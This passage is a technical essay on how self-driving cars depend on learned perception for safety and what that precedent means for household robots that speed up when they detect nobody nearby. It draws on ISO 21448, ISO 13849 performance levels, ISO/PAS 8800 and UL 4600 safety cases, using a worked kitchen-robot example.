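# Automated Driving as a Precedent for Household Robots Whose Safety Depends on Learned Perception

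## How self-driving cars set their speed from perception, and how robot limits are set

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole task of driving a vehicle with no person supervising. Robotaxis with such systems carry passengers in several American cities. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs the largest of these fleets, reported more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The cars set their own speed using learned perception, which is software, usually a neural network trained on examples, that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. When the software also interprets objects and situations, for example that a stopped bus is unloading children, engineers call this scene understanding.

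A household robot moves around and handles objects near people who have no training in working with it. If it always moves slowly, its maker can defend its safety fairly easily, but it takes a long time to clear a table. If it speeds up when its software detects no one in the room, people's safety depends on that detection being correct. Self-driving cars have depended on software in this way for years, on public roads and with published crash data, which makes them the obvious precedent to examine.

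### From sensors to speed

*The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes cars, drones and robots as repeating four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. Sensors produce measurements, and software derives more abstract facts from them, much as an instrument derives altitude from air pressure. The measurements and derived facts together form a world model, which the machine uses to make decisions. Engineers can build the steps with conventional code, machine learning or a mixture. McDermid and colleagues analyze errors in the world model separately from bad decisions that a machine would make even with a perfect model, because the two call for different safety requirements.

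Engineers divide the work more finely for cars. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a joint paper from Audi, BMW, Intel, Baidu and other companies, lists five core capabilities in order: locate the vehicle, perceive the relevant objects nearby, predict what they will do, make a lawful, collision-free plan, and carry it out. Zoox (2026), Amazon's robotaxi company, lists the same five functions for its own vehicles.

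Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a fuller account of one such chain. A network called the sensor fusion encoder merges data over time from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and outputs a list of objects with their attributes. A second, slower network, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, works from the camera images and handles rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle ahead is on fire, and this network can supply a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route, even though the lanes may be physically clear. The decoder takes both networks' output, predicts how other road users will move and generates trajectories for the car.

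A trajectory is a path with times attached, so it includes the car's speed. A plan that moves the car 10 meters in one second sets its average speed at 10 meters per second. The slides in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) show the same decoder producing both driving actions and predictions about other road users.

Neither company describes a separate certified speed limiter behind this chain. Zoox applies ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems, to its sensors, computers, actuator controllers and firmware, and assigns integrity levels to the safety goals for that hardware. Those levels are good grounds to expect the brakes to work when the software commands them, but they do not establish that the software will command braking for a particular person in the road. For that, Zoox relies on an estimate, from simulation and road driving, of how many miles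 its cars will cover per collision, per injury and per death.

In human-supervised driver-assistance systems, perception software often has no integrity level. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) explain that under ISO 26262, engineers grade a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how easily a driver could control it. The driver's presence lowers many grades to "quality management", the class below the lowest integrity level. They argue that perception software in this class can still cause harm even when nothing is broken, through what ISO 21448 calls a functional insufficiency. They also expect some systems to move to higher levels as automation removes the driver who could have intervened.

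A limiter set to one fixed speed would be of little use to a car, because no single speed on a city street is both fast enough for traffic and harmless to a pedestrian the software has missed. The car may move only when its perception system detects a clear road ahead, and it has to stop if that system fails. But when the system misses a person, its output is the same as for an empty road.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), filed with the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, Zoox described a car that had stopped, or was moving at less than 0.5 meters per second, with a person lying right beside it. In rare circumstances, the software could lose track of the person and the car could start moving again, so keeping the car stopped depended on continuing to track the person. Zoox considered the loss of tracking highly unlikely at higher speeds.

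### The checks around learned perception

Developers know that any one network will sometimes be wrong, so they don't rely on it alone. Most use several types of sensor. According to Waymo, lidar measures three-dimensional shape, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar measures velocity and works through rain, fog and dust. A pedestrian in dark clothing may barely show up on camera at night but still return a clear lidar signal.

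Some designs add a second check of the finished plan. Zoox runs a collision checker in parallel with its main software, with its own perception and algorithms, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it can veto a trajectory that the main system has planned. The checker is also partly learned. A Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, describes its perception as a combination of geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning. Waymo has an onboard validation layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. Waymo describes the layer as both independent and AI-based. According to its 2025 post, the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them, and neither Waymo post describes a second set of perception models for the check. If the layer uses the main system's list of objects, it will reject a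 plan that would hit a pedestrian only if the pedestrian is on the list.

A second check helps less if it tends to fail on the same occasions as the main system. Suppose the main perception system misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the checker misses one in 100. If the misses are unrelated, both systems miss the same person once in a million encounters. If both miss people for the same reason, such as a person lying flat and half hidden by a parked car, the joint rate could be as high as one in 10,000, and the checker would add nothing. None of the companies' descriptions includes a measured joint rate.

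Waymo uses its detailed maps as one more input, a kind of memory of the road layout, which leaves more onboard computing for whatever is new or moving. The maps show where a crosswalk is, but the car has to perceive whether anyone is on it.

Remote staff are a further layer, but a slow one. Zoox's remote workers can approve or suggest a route when a car asks for help, but they never drive. Waymo described a similar arrangement in *Sharing our safety framework* (2020), in which its fleet response team can confirm what the system is seeing and add information while the car does all the driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) also bars remote operators from driving. An operator may confirm a maneuver that the system proposes while the vehicle is stationary, or tell the vehicle to stop. Once it has stopped, the operator may ask it to creep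 to a better place at no more than 6 km/h. Remote staff working under these rules can help with a blocked street, but they can do little when a car at 40 km/h fails to detect a person, because the car does not ask for help with someone its software has not reported.

Self-driving systems differ in their sensors, maps and software. According to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Tesla's Cybercab has no lidar or radar, only eight cameras that feed a neural network. Tesla also claims that its software needs no maps made in advance, according to Contrary Research, whereas Waymo may spend months mapping a new city. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds the two closer than their marketing suggests, with large vision-language models in both. The main difference it identifies is Waymo's extra sensor-fusion module, which is there for fast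 reactions. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on a single end-to-end network introduces risk because even the best models hallucinate. Thirumalai has a commercial interest in this view, but the dispute matters for robots because a safety record that a company earned with three kinds of sensor and a separate checker is weak evidence for a machine with cameras alone.

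### Where the car may drive, and what it does when it cannot

Every automated driving system has an operational design domain, meaning the conditions, such as places, weather, speeds and users, for which its developer designed it. According to the EU's rules on driver assistance, an automated driving system, unlike driver assistance, can manage every situation reasonably expected within its domain without further input from the driver. The system may still have to slow down within its domain. The European Commission lists a temporary cut in maximum speed among the permissible responses to bad weather, a failure or an approaching domain boundary.

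Software also has to determine whether the car is inside its domain, and it relies partly on perception to do so. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a feature that allows hands-off driving on divided highways. If perception wrongly detects clear lane markings, the feature switches on where it should not, and the driver lets go of the wheel.

When a system cannot continue safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Reaching that state requires some working equipment, so Wood and colleagues list a second group of capabilities: noticing that normal performance is missing, reducing what the system attempts, and continuing within tighter bounds. Zoox builds in duplicate hardware so that critical functions survive a fault. According to the company's brochure (Zoox, 2025), its test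 vehicles can also make a safe stop when they meet an unknown situation, though they have a human operator on board.

A stop is not always safe, since a car can come to rest in a live lane. UN News (2026) reported the adoption in June 2026 of the first global rules for automated driving systems, and the drafts use the term "mitigated risk condition" (MRC). SAE, the engineers' standards body, commented on the reporting duties in *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026). According to SAE, manufacturers would have to report a car that failed to reach the condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, a term the text left undefined. The UN Regulation is still pending. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's parties on 30 July that they had six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

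### How a conventional robot's limits work

Manufacturers usually limit a robot's speed or force without relying on scene understanding or information about who is in the room. They set a fixed maximum, and a small, simple control function enforces it. To limit speed, sensors measure how fast each joint turns, and a controller uses those readings to compute how fast the hand is moving. If the computed speed exceeds the limit, the controller cuts power to the motors and applies the brakes. The function can still fail, because a sensor can stick or a relay can weld shut, but engineers have decades of data on how often such parts fail.

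A safety-rated limit is a bound on speed, force or reach, enforced by a control function whose failure rate the manufacturer has shown to be below a stated figure. For machinery the main standard is ISO 13849-1, which grades safety functions in five performance levels. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, quotes the definition of a performance level as a discrete level that specifies how well the safety-related parts of a control system perform a safety function under foreseeable conditions. Each level covers a range of dangerous failure rates per hour, where a dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to work. The ranges below come from Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)*, and the right-hand column converts them into hours.

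| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours |

A million hours is about 114 years of continuous running for one robot. Ten thousand household robots that each work two hours a day run for 7.3 million hours a year, and at level d their speed function would fail dangerously about one to seven times in that year. Most of those failures would hurt nobody, because an injury would also require the arm to move too fast with a person in its way.

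*PL Parameters*, by the sensor maker Keyence, lists the main factors that determine the level: the structure of the circuit (one channel or two), the mean time to a dangerous failure of its parts, the share of dangerous failures that built-in diagnostics detect, and protection against causes that disable both channels at once. A single channel whose parts fail dangerously once in 30 years (262,800 hours) on average has a rate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is level b. If diagnostics detect 90 percent of those failures and stop the machine in time, the undetected remainder is 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, within the range of level d. A full calculation gives a worse figure because the diagnostics can also fail. ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (2026) gives more exact formulas for one- and two-channel designs.

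The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 renamed the rate the "average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour". DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, notes that the change has no technical effect. The new name fits the method better, because the arithmetic assumes that failures arrive at a steady average rate. A summary of ISO's draft technical report states this assumption and leaves users to verify that it fits their system. It is a reasonable approximation for relays and joint sensors. But when a neural network overlooks a crouching child, no part has worn out, and the network will probably overlook the same child in the same light every time. None of Keyence's four inputs measures this kind of repeatable error.

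### The kitchen robot

Suppose a wheeled robot with two arms works in a family kitchen. By default, its hands move at no more than 0.25 meters per second, but the limit rises to 1.0 meters per second when its cameras detect nobody nearby (both speeds are illustrative). Relaxing a limit in this way means letting the robot move faster, push harder or reach further than its default because of what it perceives.

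At the higher speed the hand has sixteen times the kinetic energy, because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. It also crosses half a meter in half a second, compared with two seconds at the default speed, so a person has far less time to step back.

A conventional rated function can enforce both limits. Joint sensors can confirm to level d or better that the hand stays under 0.25 or under 1.0 meters per second, but they cannot confirm which limit should apply, because that depends on the cameras. If a camera goes dark and the software notices, the hand slows to 0.25 and the robot carries on working, a fallback that a car in traffic does not have. If the cameras work but the network fails to report a toddler behind the kitchen island, the hand moves at 1.0 even though every rated component is working. For the camera check to match a level d function, such missed detections would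 have to happen less than once in a million hours of operation. Even then, equal failure rates would understate the risk from the cameras, because a speed monitor can fail in an empty kitchen, whereas a missed detection always involves someone who is there.

Like the robot at 1.0 meters per second, a driverless car has no rated limit to fall back on. The question is therefore how far the evidence from cars supports a household robot whose limits on speed, force or reach are relaxed when its scene understanding indicates that they can be.

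Several kinds of evidence bear on the safety of machines that rely on learned perception. ISO 21448 covers what developers must do when a system works as designed but still isn't good enough, and UL 4600 covers safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers can calculate the speed from which a machine can stop in time and how much testing is needed to support a claimed failure rate. Researchers have staged encounters between these machines and people or dummies, and counted the failures. Automated fleets have driven enough miles for statisticians to compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Crash investigations and recall files reconstruct individual failures in detail. There is less evidence for the home, mainly standards for service robots and a short record of injuries.

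## What ISO 21448 requires when nothing is broken but performance falls short

The software in an emergency braking system can mistake a road sign for a vehicle ahead even when every part of the system works as its designers specified. Engineers who follow ISO 26262, the standard for faults in a car's electronics, assume that a vehicle is safe as long as its parts meet their specifications. That assumption works well for a brake light but fails for this kind of braking error.

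ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers systems that can be dangerous even when nothing in them is broken. Its introduction gives three examples. The system may perceive its surroundings wrongly, cope badly with variations in sensor input or weather, or make decisions that surprise the people around it. ISO adds that these problems matter particularly for systems that use machine learning.

The two standards divide hazards by cause. If a car hits a pedestrian, the failure falls under ISO 26262 if a camera cable came loose, and under ISO 21448 if the camera worked but the network didn't detect the pedestrian. A separate ISO standard covers attacks by hackers.

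ISO 21448 is a voluntary standard, but regulators have given it some force. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023), the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires safety auditors to be competent in ISO 21448, and German law accepts compliance with the standard as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

### What counts as falling short

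ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which it defines as the "absence of unreasonable risk" from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies in what the system is meant to do or in how engineers built it. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and harm means injury to people, not damage to property. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts".

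In ISO 21448, "intended functionality" means only what the developer has specified. Putze and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, point out that society's demands, the engineers' intentions and the written specification can all differ.

A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in performance. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behavior. ISO's examples are a cruise control that follows too closely because the specification of its following distance is incomplete, and a car that cannot handle an unusual road sign because the specification omits the sign. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range or the computer's processing power.

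Learned perception blurs the distinction between a gap in the specification and a shortfall in performance. Engineers don't write down what a pedestrian looks like, because the network learns this from training images. Suppose a network often misses people in wheelchairs because few of its training images showed any. This is poor performance, but it is caused by a gap in the training images, which are the closest thing the network has to a specification. The remedy matters more to the developer than the category. More images could help this network, but they couldn't extend the range of its camera.

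### From triggering condition to harm

ISO describes a chain of causes that leads to injury. It starts with a triggering condition, a specific condition in a scenario that sets off a reaction in the system. The condition exposes a functional insufficiency in some element, such as the perception software, and that element produces a wrong output. This contributes to hazardous behavior by the whole vehicle, such as braking hard for no reason. That behavior creates a hazard, a potential source of harm.

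Whether anyone is hurt then depends on the surroundings and on whether someone can regain control. A car that brakes for no reason on an empty road will rarely injure anybody. If a truck is following closely, the same braking can cause a collision unless the truck driver reacts in time.

Putze and colleagues give the example of an automated car following a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The car's sensors can observe the truck's load only partially, which is a performance insufficiency, so the car doesn't increase its distance. This omission is the hazardous behavior, and it becomes dangerous when the ice starts to slide off. The car may also have an insufficiency of specification, in the form of a badly designed evasive maneuver for falling loads. In that case the falling ice is the triggering condition, and the car may swerve into a vehicle in the next lane. A developer who analyzes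 only one of these two routes to injury will underestimate the risk.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as the triggering condition when the system misses an object. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), which adapts the ISO model to AI components, includes both the missed object and anything that helped hide it, such as bad weather or the object's unusual appearance. Low sun is therefore a triggering condition only in combination with an object, such as a pedestrian in front of it. The pedestrian, who is the potential victim, is then part of the triggering condition.

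ISO 21448 separates the probability of meeting a triggering condition from the exposure to scenarios in which the hazard can hurt someone. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that developers must allow for any statistical dependence between the two. In a kitchen the dependence could be strong. Suppose steam blurs the robot's cameras 5 percent of the time and someone stands within reach 20 percent of the time. If the two were independent, they would coincide 1 percent of the time. But steam usually means that someone is cooking, so the true figure could be close to 5 percent.

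Some insufficiencies are dangerous only in combination, as when a car's main system and its collision checker both miss the same pedestrian. ISO calls these multiple-point functional insufficiencies.

Misuse can contribute to harm. A driver who switches on a highway feature in a city can directly trigger hazardous behavior. A driver who falls asleep while supervising a driver-assistance system doesn't trigger hazardous behavior, but can no longer correct the system's mistakes. The standard covers both kinds of misuse when they are reasonably foreseeable, but excludes deliberate abuse.

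Putze and colleagues found that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behavior", although the ISO 21448 definitions of hazard, triggering condition and functional insufficiency all depend on it. They propose starting from harm, then defining a hazard as any potential source of harm and hazardous behavior as behavior that can lead to a hazard. Engineers can look for weak points without these changes, but the changes matter more to anyone who wants to assign a probability to each step of the model, because two teams working from loose definitions may count different events.

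### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, based on whether the developer knows about the scenario and whether it leads to hazardous behavior. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Tests have shown that the car misses pedestrians against low sun | The car reliably stops for pedestrians at noon |
| Unknown | The car would misread a person carrying a large mirror, but nobody has tried it | The car would stop for a person on stilts, but nobody has tried it |

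The developer aims to shrink both hazardous areas. Testing and driving reveal unknown scenarios, and design changes make hazardous ones harmless. Developers need to repeat their earlier tests on new versions of the software, because a retrained network may miss something the old one detected.

The two hazardous areas call for different evidence. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains that verification concentrates on the known hazardous scenarios, where engineers can look for the exact boundary between success and failure. Validation concentrates on the unknown ones, which nobody can list, so developers have to estimate the remaining risk from how often surprises turn up in varied testing. Many hours without a surprise are good evidence only if the testing resembled the conditions of use.

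### The work, clause by clause

Clauses 5 to 13 of ISO 21448 describe a process that developers may repeat several times. In clause 5, developers specify what the system should do and how they will build it, including its known performance limits and how they will address those limits.

Clause 6 requires developers to identify hazards and decide which need further work. ISO 21448 uses severity and controllability from ISO 26262, but developers only have to determine whether each is zero. They can set a hazardous behavior aside if every hazard it causes is harmless or controllable in general. For every other hazardous behavior, they must define an acceptance criterion, which is the level below which the remaining risk counts as reasonable.

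When Abbaspour and colleagues analyzed a hands-free driving feature under ISO 26262, they graded its accidental activation as class 2 for severity, exposure and controllability. This combination falls into "quality management", below the lowest safety level. Under ISO 21448 they ignored exposure, and because severity and controllability were both above zero, the hazard needed an assessment of its residual risk.

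Putze and colleagues call this simplified grading a step back from ISO 26262 and object that ISO gives no general reason for dropping exposure. They are right that the simplified grading cannot rank hazards. But as a first filter it is stricter than ISO 26262, because a developer cannot dismiss a serious hazard just for being rare.

Under Clause 7, developers systematically search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions in the sensors, the planning algorithms, the actuators and the ways people might misuse the system. They then judge whether the system's response is acceptable. According to Putze and colleagues, the remaining risk must be below the acceptance criterion, and there must be no known scenario that could lead to unreasonable risk for specific road users. The second condition means that a good average cannot excuse a known danger to one group. A robot maker who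 applied the same rule could not use an excellent record among adults to offset a tendency to miss crawling infants.

If the response is not acceptable, developers move to clause 8 and change the system. They can improve it, for example with a better sensor, hand authority over to a person, or take measures against misuse. They can also impose a functional restriction, limiting what the system does in conditions where it performs badly. A car might drive more slowly in fog, or not drive at all. A household robot can use such restrictions more freely than a car in traffic, but they work only if the machine can detect the conditions they apply to. After any change, developers return to clause 5, because a modified system can have new weaknesses.

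Under clause 9, developers plan verification and validation. They choose test methods and translate the acceptance criterion into validation targets, such as a number of test hours without hazardous behavior. Under clause 10, they test the known scenarios, first for sensing, planning and actuation separately and then for the whole system. Under clause 11, they look for unknown hazardous scenarios. ISO's recommended methods include open-ended exploration in real traffic and long-term fleet testing, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025).

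Hodge and colleagues at the University of York show how developers might automate part of this search. They had a language model write scenarios for an autonomous system from its requirements and a description of its environment, then had a second model criticize the scenarios. A simulator ran the revised scenarios, and the software then generated variations on those in which the system came close to failing. This can find combinations that a human tester would not think of, but only among the objects and effects that the simulator can represent.

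Under clause 12, developers review all this work, argue that they have achieved SOTIF, and recommend for or against release. UL 4600 gives much more detail on how to build such an argument. Clause 13, which ISO added in the 2022 edition, requires developers to watch for new problems after release, resolve them, and check whether their estimate of the remaining risk was right.

Monitoring depends on failures becoming visible. A car that hits a pedestrian leaves a crash report, but a kitchen robot that sweeps its arm past an unseen toddler may leave no trace, because the robot will have logged an empty room. Its maker would need another source of information, such as contact sensors in the arm or a person reviewing video samples, and video from inside a home raises privacy problems.

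### How developers justify the remaining risk

ISO 21448 contains no figure for acceptable risk. Developers may set a criterion in words or in numbers, and ISO lists four rationales that can support one:

- **GAMAB**, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be no worse overall than a comparable existing one.
- **Positive risk balance** requires the harm that the system prevents to outweigh the harm that it causes.
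- **ALARP**, or "as low as reasonably practicable", requires developers to keep reducing risk until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
- **Minimum endogenous mortality** compares the added risk of death with the natural death rate of the age group in which that rate is lowest.

Betschinske and colleagues take emergency braking as an example, following an annex to the standard. The hazardous behavior is braking for no reason, which can cause a rear-end collision. The criterion is that the system may not do this more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers in a country covered 1 trillion kilometers in a year and had 500,000 such collisions (made-up figures), the system could brake for no reason at most once in 2 million kilometers.

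The criterion is strict because most unnecessary braking doesn't end in a collision. Betschinske and colleagues point out that it is also lenient, because the system gets credit for preventing every rear-end collision when it can prevent only some.

The choice of rationale could decide whether a kitchen robot is acceptable. Under GAMAB, the maker must choose what to compare the robot with. If the comparison is the same robot with its hands limited to 0.25 meters per second, the faster version will struggle to pass, because speed adds risk. If the comparison is a tired parent carrying a pan of boiling water past a toddler, it may pass easily. Under ALARP, the maker could always reduce risk by keeping the 0.25 limit, so it would have to argue that the time saved is worth the added danger. For a positive risk balance, the maker would need to know how many injuries the robot prevents. This rationale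 may be the hardest to satisfy, because a robot that clears the table, unlike an emergency braking system, isn't built to prevent injuries.

### Three kitchen scenarios

The table applies the chain of causes to the kitchen robot. In every row, the hazardous behavior is that the hand moves at up to 1.0 meters per second when it should stay below 0.25.

| Triggering condition | Functional insufficiency | How someone gets hurt | Possible modification | Test |
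|---|---|---|---|---|
| A toddler crouches behind the kitchen island, out of view | Specification: the rule treats "nobody seen" as "nobody there" | The toddler stands up and reaches onto the counter as the hand crosses it | Keep the lower limit while any hiding place near the arm is out of view | Put a child-sized dummy in each blind spot and record the limit that the robot applies |
| Steam blurs the camera's view of an adult at the stove | Performance: the network misses people in blurred images | The adult turns around into the path of the hand | Add radar, or keep the lower limit when the image loses contrast | Place a dummy at the stove and increase the steam in steps |
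| An adult stands 1.2 meters away, and the specification defines "nearby" as within 1 meter | Specification: the distance ignores how quickly people move | The adult steps forward to take a glass | Widen the distance according to walking speed and the robot's stopping time | Move a dummy toward the arm at walking speed and measure the speed of the hand at contact |

A better network would help only with the steam. The toddler behind the island does not appear in the camera images, and in the last row the cameras detect the adult correctly. A maker who measured only the network's accuracy on a set of images would miss both problems.

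The modifications for the toddler and the steam are functional restrictions, and their reliability varies. The steam restriction depends on image contrast, which a simple calculation can measure without recognizing anything in the image. The toddler restriction needs a correct model of the room to work out which hiding places are out of view, and the furniture may have moved since the robot built its model. It may also remove most of the benefit. In a kitchen with an island, some hiding place will nearly always be out of view, so the robot would rarely be allowed to speed up unless the maker installed more cameras in the room.

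After testing and resolving these three scenarios, the maker would still have to deal with unknown ones. A guest might lie on the floor to look under the fridge, or a child might wear a costume that hides the shape of a body. Clause 11 would require the maker to show that any scenarios still undiscovered were rare enough, which would take testing in many homes.

### What ISO 21448 leaves open

Developers have great freedom in how they meet the standard. Putze and colleagues found that the binding "shall" statements appear only in each clause's short list of objectives, and that clauses 6, 7 and 9 allow developers to evaluate every risk in words alone. They contrast this with civil aviation, where engineers must show that catastrophic failure conditions occur less than once in a billion hours. A company can therefore comply with ISO 21448 and still have a weak criterion, so judging a claim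 of compliance requires seeing the criterion and the evidence.

ISO 21448 applies only to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. But its description of the systems that need it would fit a household robot well, since it covers functions that depend on situational awareness from "complex sensors and processing algorithms". Hodge and colleagues have already used its clauses to organize tests of autonomous navigation, and they count assistive and delivery robots among the safety-critical systems they have in mind. A robot maker could use the method the same way, but would have to replace the parts that are specific to traffic, such as collision statistics and the expected reactions of other drivers.

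ISO 21448 also says little about how to train or test a neural network, and what it does say is in an annex of guidance. The standard requires developers to find out whether a network misses people in steam, but it gives them much less help in deciding how many images of steam to collect or how to show that the retrained network is good enough.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and the revisions

ISO addressed this last point in December 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the parts of a vehicle that use AI. Its additions include a model of how errors arise in AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements for them, and guidance on testing them, analyzing their safety and monitoring them in use. If developers retrain a network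 after release, they have to validate and approve it again before deploying it.

The largest practical addition in ISO/PAS 8800 is a separate life cycle for datasets, with requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers must be able to trace each safety requirement for the AI to the matching data requirements, and back again. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how reviewers check that each data requirement is unambiguous, feasible and verifiable. For the kitchen robot, a requirement to detect adults in steam would lead to a requirement for images of people at stoves, with specified amounts of steam and a specified variety of clothing and lighting. Without such a link, a developer may collect a million images but almost none of people in steam.

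Abbaspour and colleagues give an example of the derived requirements for software that checks whether a car is inside its operational design domain. The software must be right at least 99 percent of the time and give no more than one wrong answer in ten hours. If its confidence falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within a tenth of a second. They offer these figures as a proof of concept.

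A good network can still fall far short of what a safe vehicle needs. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest a target of one undesired event per million kilometers for the whole vehicle. At 100 km/h, a network that gives one wrong answer in ten hours gives one every 1,000 kilometers. To meet the target, the driver, the other safeguards and luck would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 wrong answers from becoming an undesired event. If the kitchen robot's check for people also gave one wrong answer in ten hours, it would be wrong 100,000 times as often as performance level d allows a speed monitor to fail, even at the lenient end of that level.

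The confidence threshold helps only if the network's confidence drops when it makes a mistake, and that may not happen when the network misses something entirely.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each AI component. The paper argues that developers have no such breakdown for cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible for now because AI applications vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly, and it leaves the analysis of vehicle hazards to other standards. According to its scope statement, ISO/PAS 8800 also does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, which most perception software uses.

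ISO is now revising all of these documents. It marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and plans to follow it with a series of ISO 8800 standards, beginning with vocabulary and general requirements that apply to any AI method. A working draft of the vocabulary for the next edition of ISO 26262 dates from March 2026.

The revision of ISO 21448 began in October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project entry by the German standards body DIN. ISO's project listing, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, shows that the committee began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026. The text still has to pass through committee drafts and ballots, so the 2022 edition remains in force. The listed scope is unchanged and covers only road vehicles.

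## Safety cases under UL 4600

Clause 12 of ISO 21448 requires developers to argue that a system is safe enough to release, but gives them little guidance on how to build the argument. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, is almost entirely about how to build it. The standard calls the argument a safety case, which it defines as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

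Safety cases are older than self-driving cars, and the definition comes from a British defense standard. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023), Waymo's account of its own method, notes that other industries often wrote safety cases only after a disaster. Britain has required them from operators of offshore oil platforms since 1992, following the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people.

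### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could be true or false. Evidence is a test result, a calculation or a record. An argument explains why the evidence, if sound, makes the claim true. Large claims rest on smaller ones, so the safety case forms a tree.

Here is a small tree for the kitchen robot in its default mode, in which the hand moves at no more than 0.25 meters per second:

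- **Claim 1:** In default mode, the robot's hand does not seriously injure anyone.
  - Argument: the hand stays slow, and contact with a slow hand is mild.
  - **Claim 1.1:** The hand stays at or below 0.25 meters per second.
    - Evidence: a failure-rate calculation to performance level d, and tests in which engineers disconnect a joint sensor and check that the motors stop.
  - **Claim 1.2:** Contact at 0.25 meters per second causes a bruise at worst.
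    - Evidence: force measurements on an instrumented dummy.

Claim 1 could be false even if all the evidence here is excellent, because a hand moving at 0.25 meters per second can cut someone if it is holding a kitchen knife. The fault is in the argument, which relies on the unstated assumption that the hand is empty. The maker could repair it by adding a claim that the robot never carries sharp or hot things near people, but then even the slow mode would depend on software recognizing knives and people.

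### Origin and editions

In April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, Mike Wagner of the safety company Edge Case Research gave a talk at Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which writes safety standards. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, UL's Deborah Prince then began discussing with him the standard that became UL 4600. Philip Koopman, Wagner's colleague and a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, led the technical work, and told a Congressional subcommittee that he was the standard's primary author (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). A panel of 31 experts, including developers, an insurer, academics and a consumer group, voted to approve the standard.

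UL published the first edition of UL 4600 on 1 April 2020. The second, in March 2022, revised the requirements for safety cases, hazards, assessment, sensors and object tracking. The third, in March 2023, added autonomous trucks. That edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still the most recent in the American National Standards Institute's catalog in June 2026.

### What a developer has to do

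UL 4600 standardizes "the safety case," Koopman told Mobility Engineering. It has no pass/fail test for vehicles and sets no acceptable level of risk. Developers can use any sensors and any design process.

Most of the standard's roughly 290 pages consist of requirements, each followed by a list of topics for the developer to consider. UL calls these topics prompt elements and grades them as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to seeing black tire treads on fresh black asphalt. Koopman describes the standard as a list of "Did you think of that?" questions. Developers can skip what does not matter for their vehicle.

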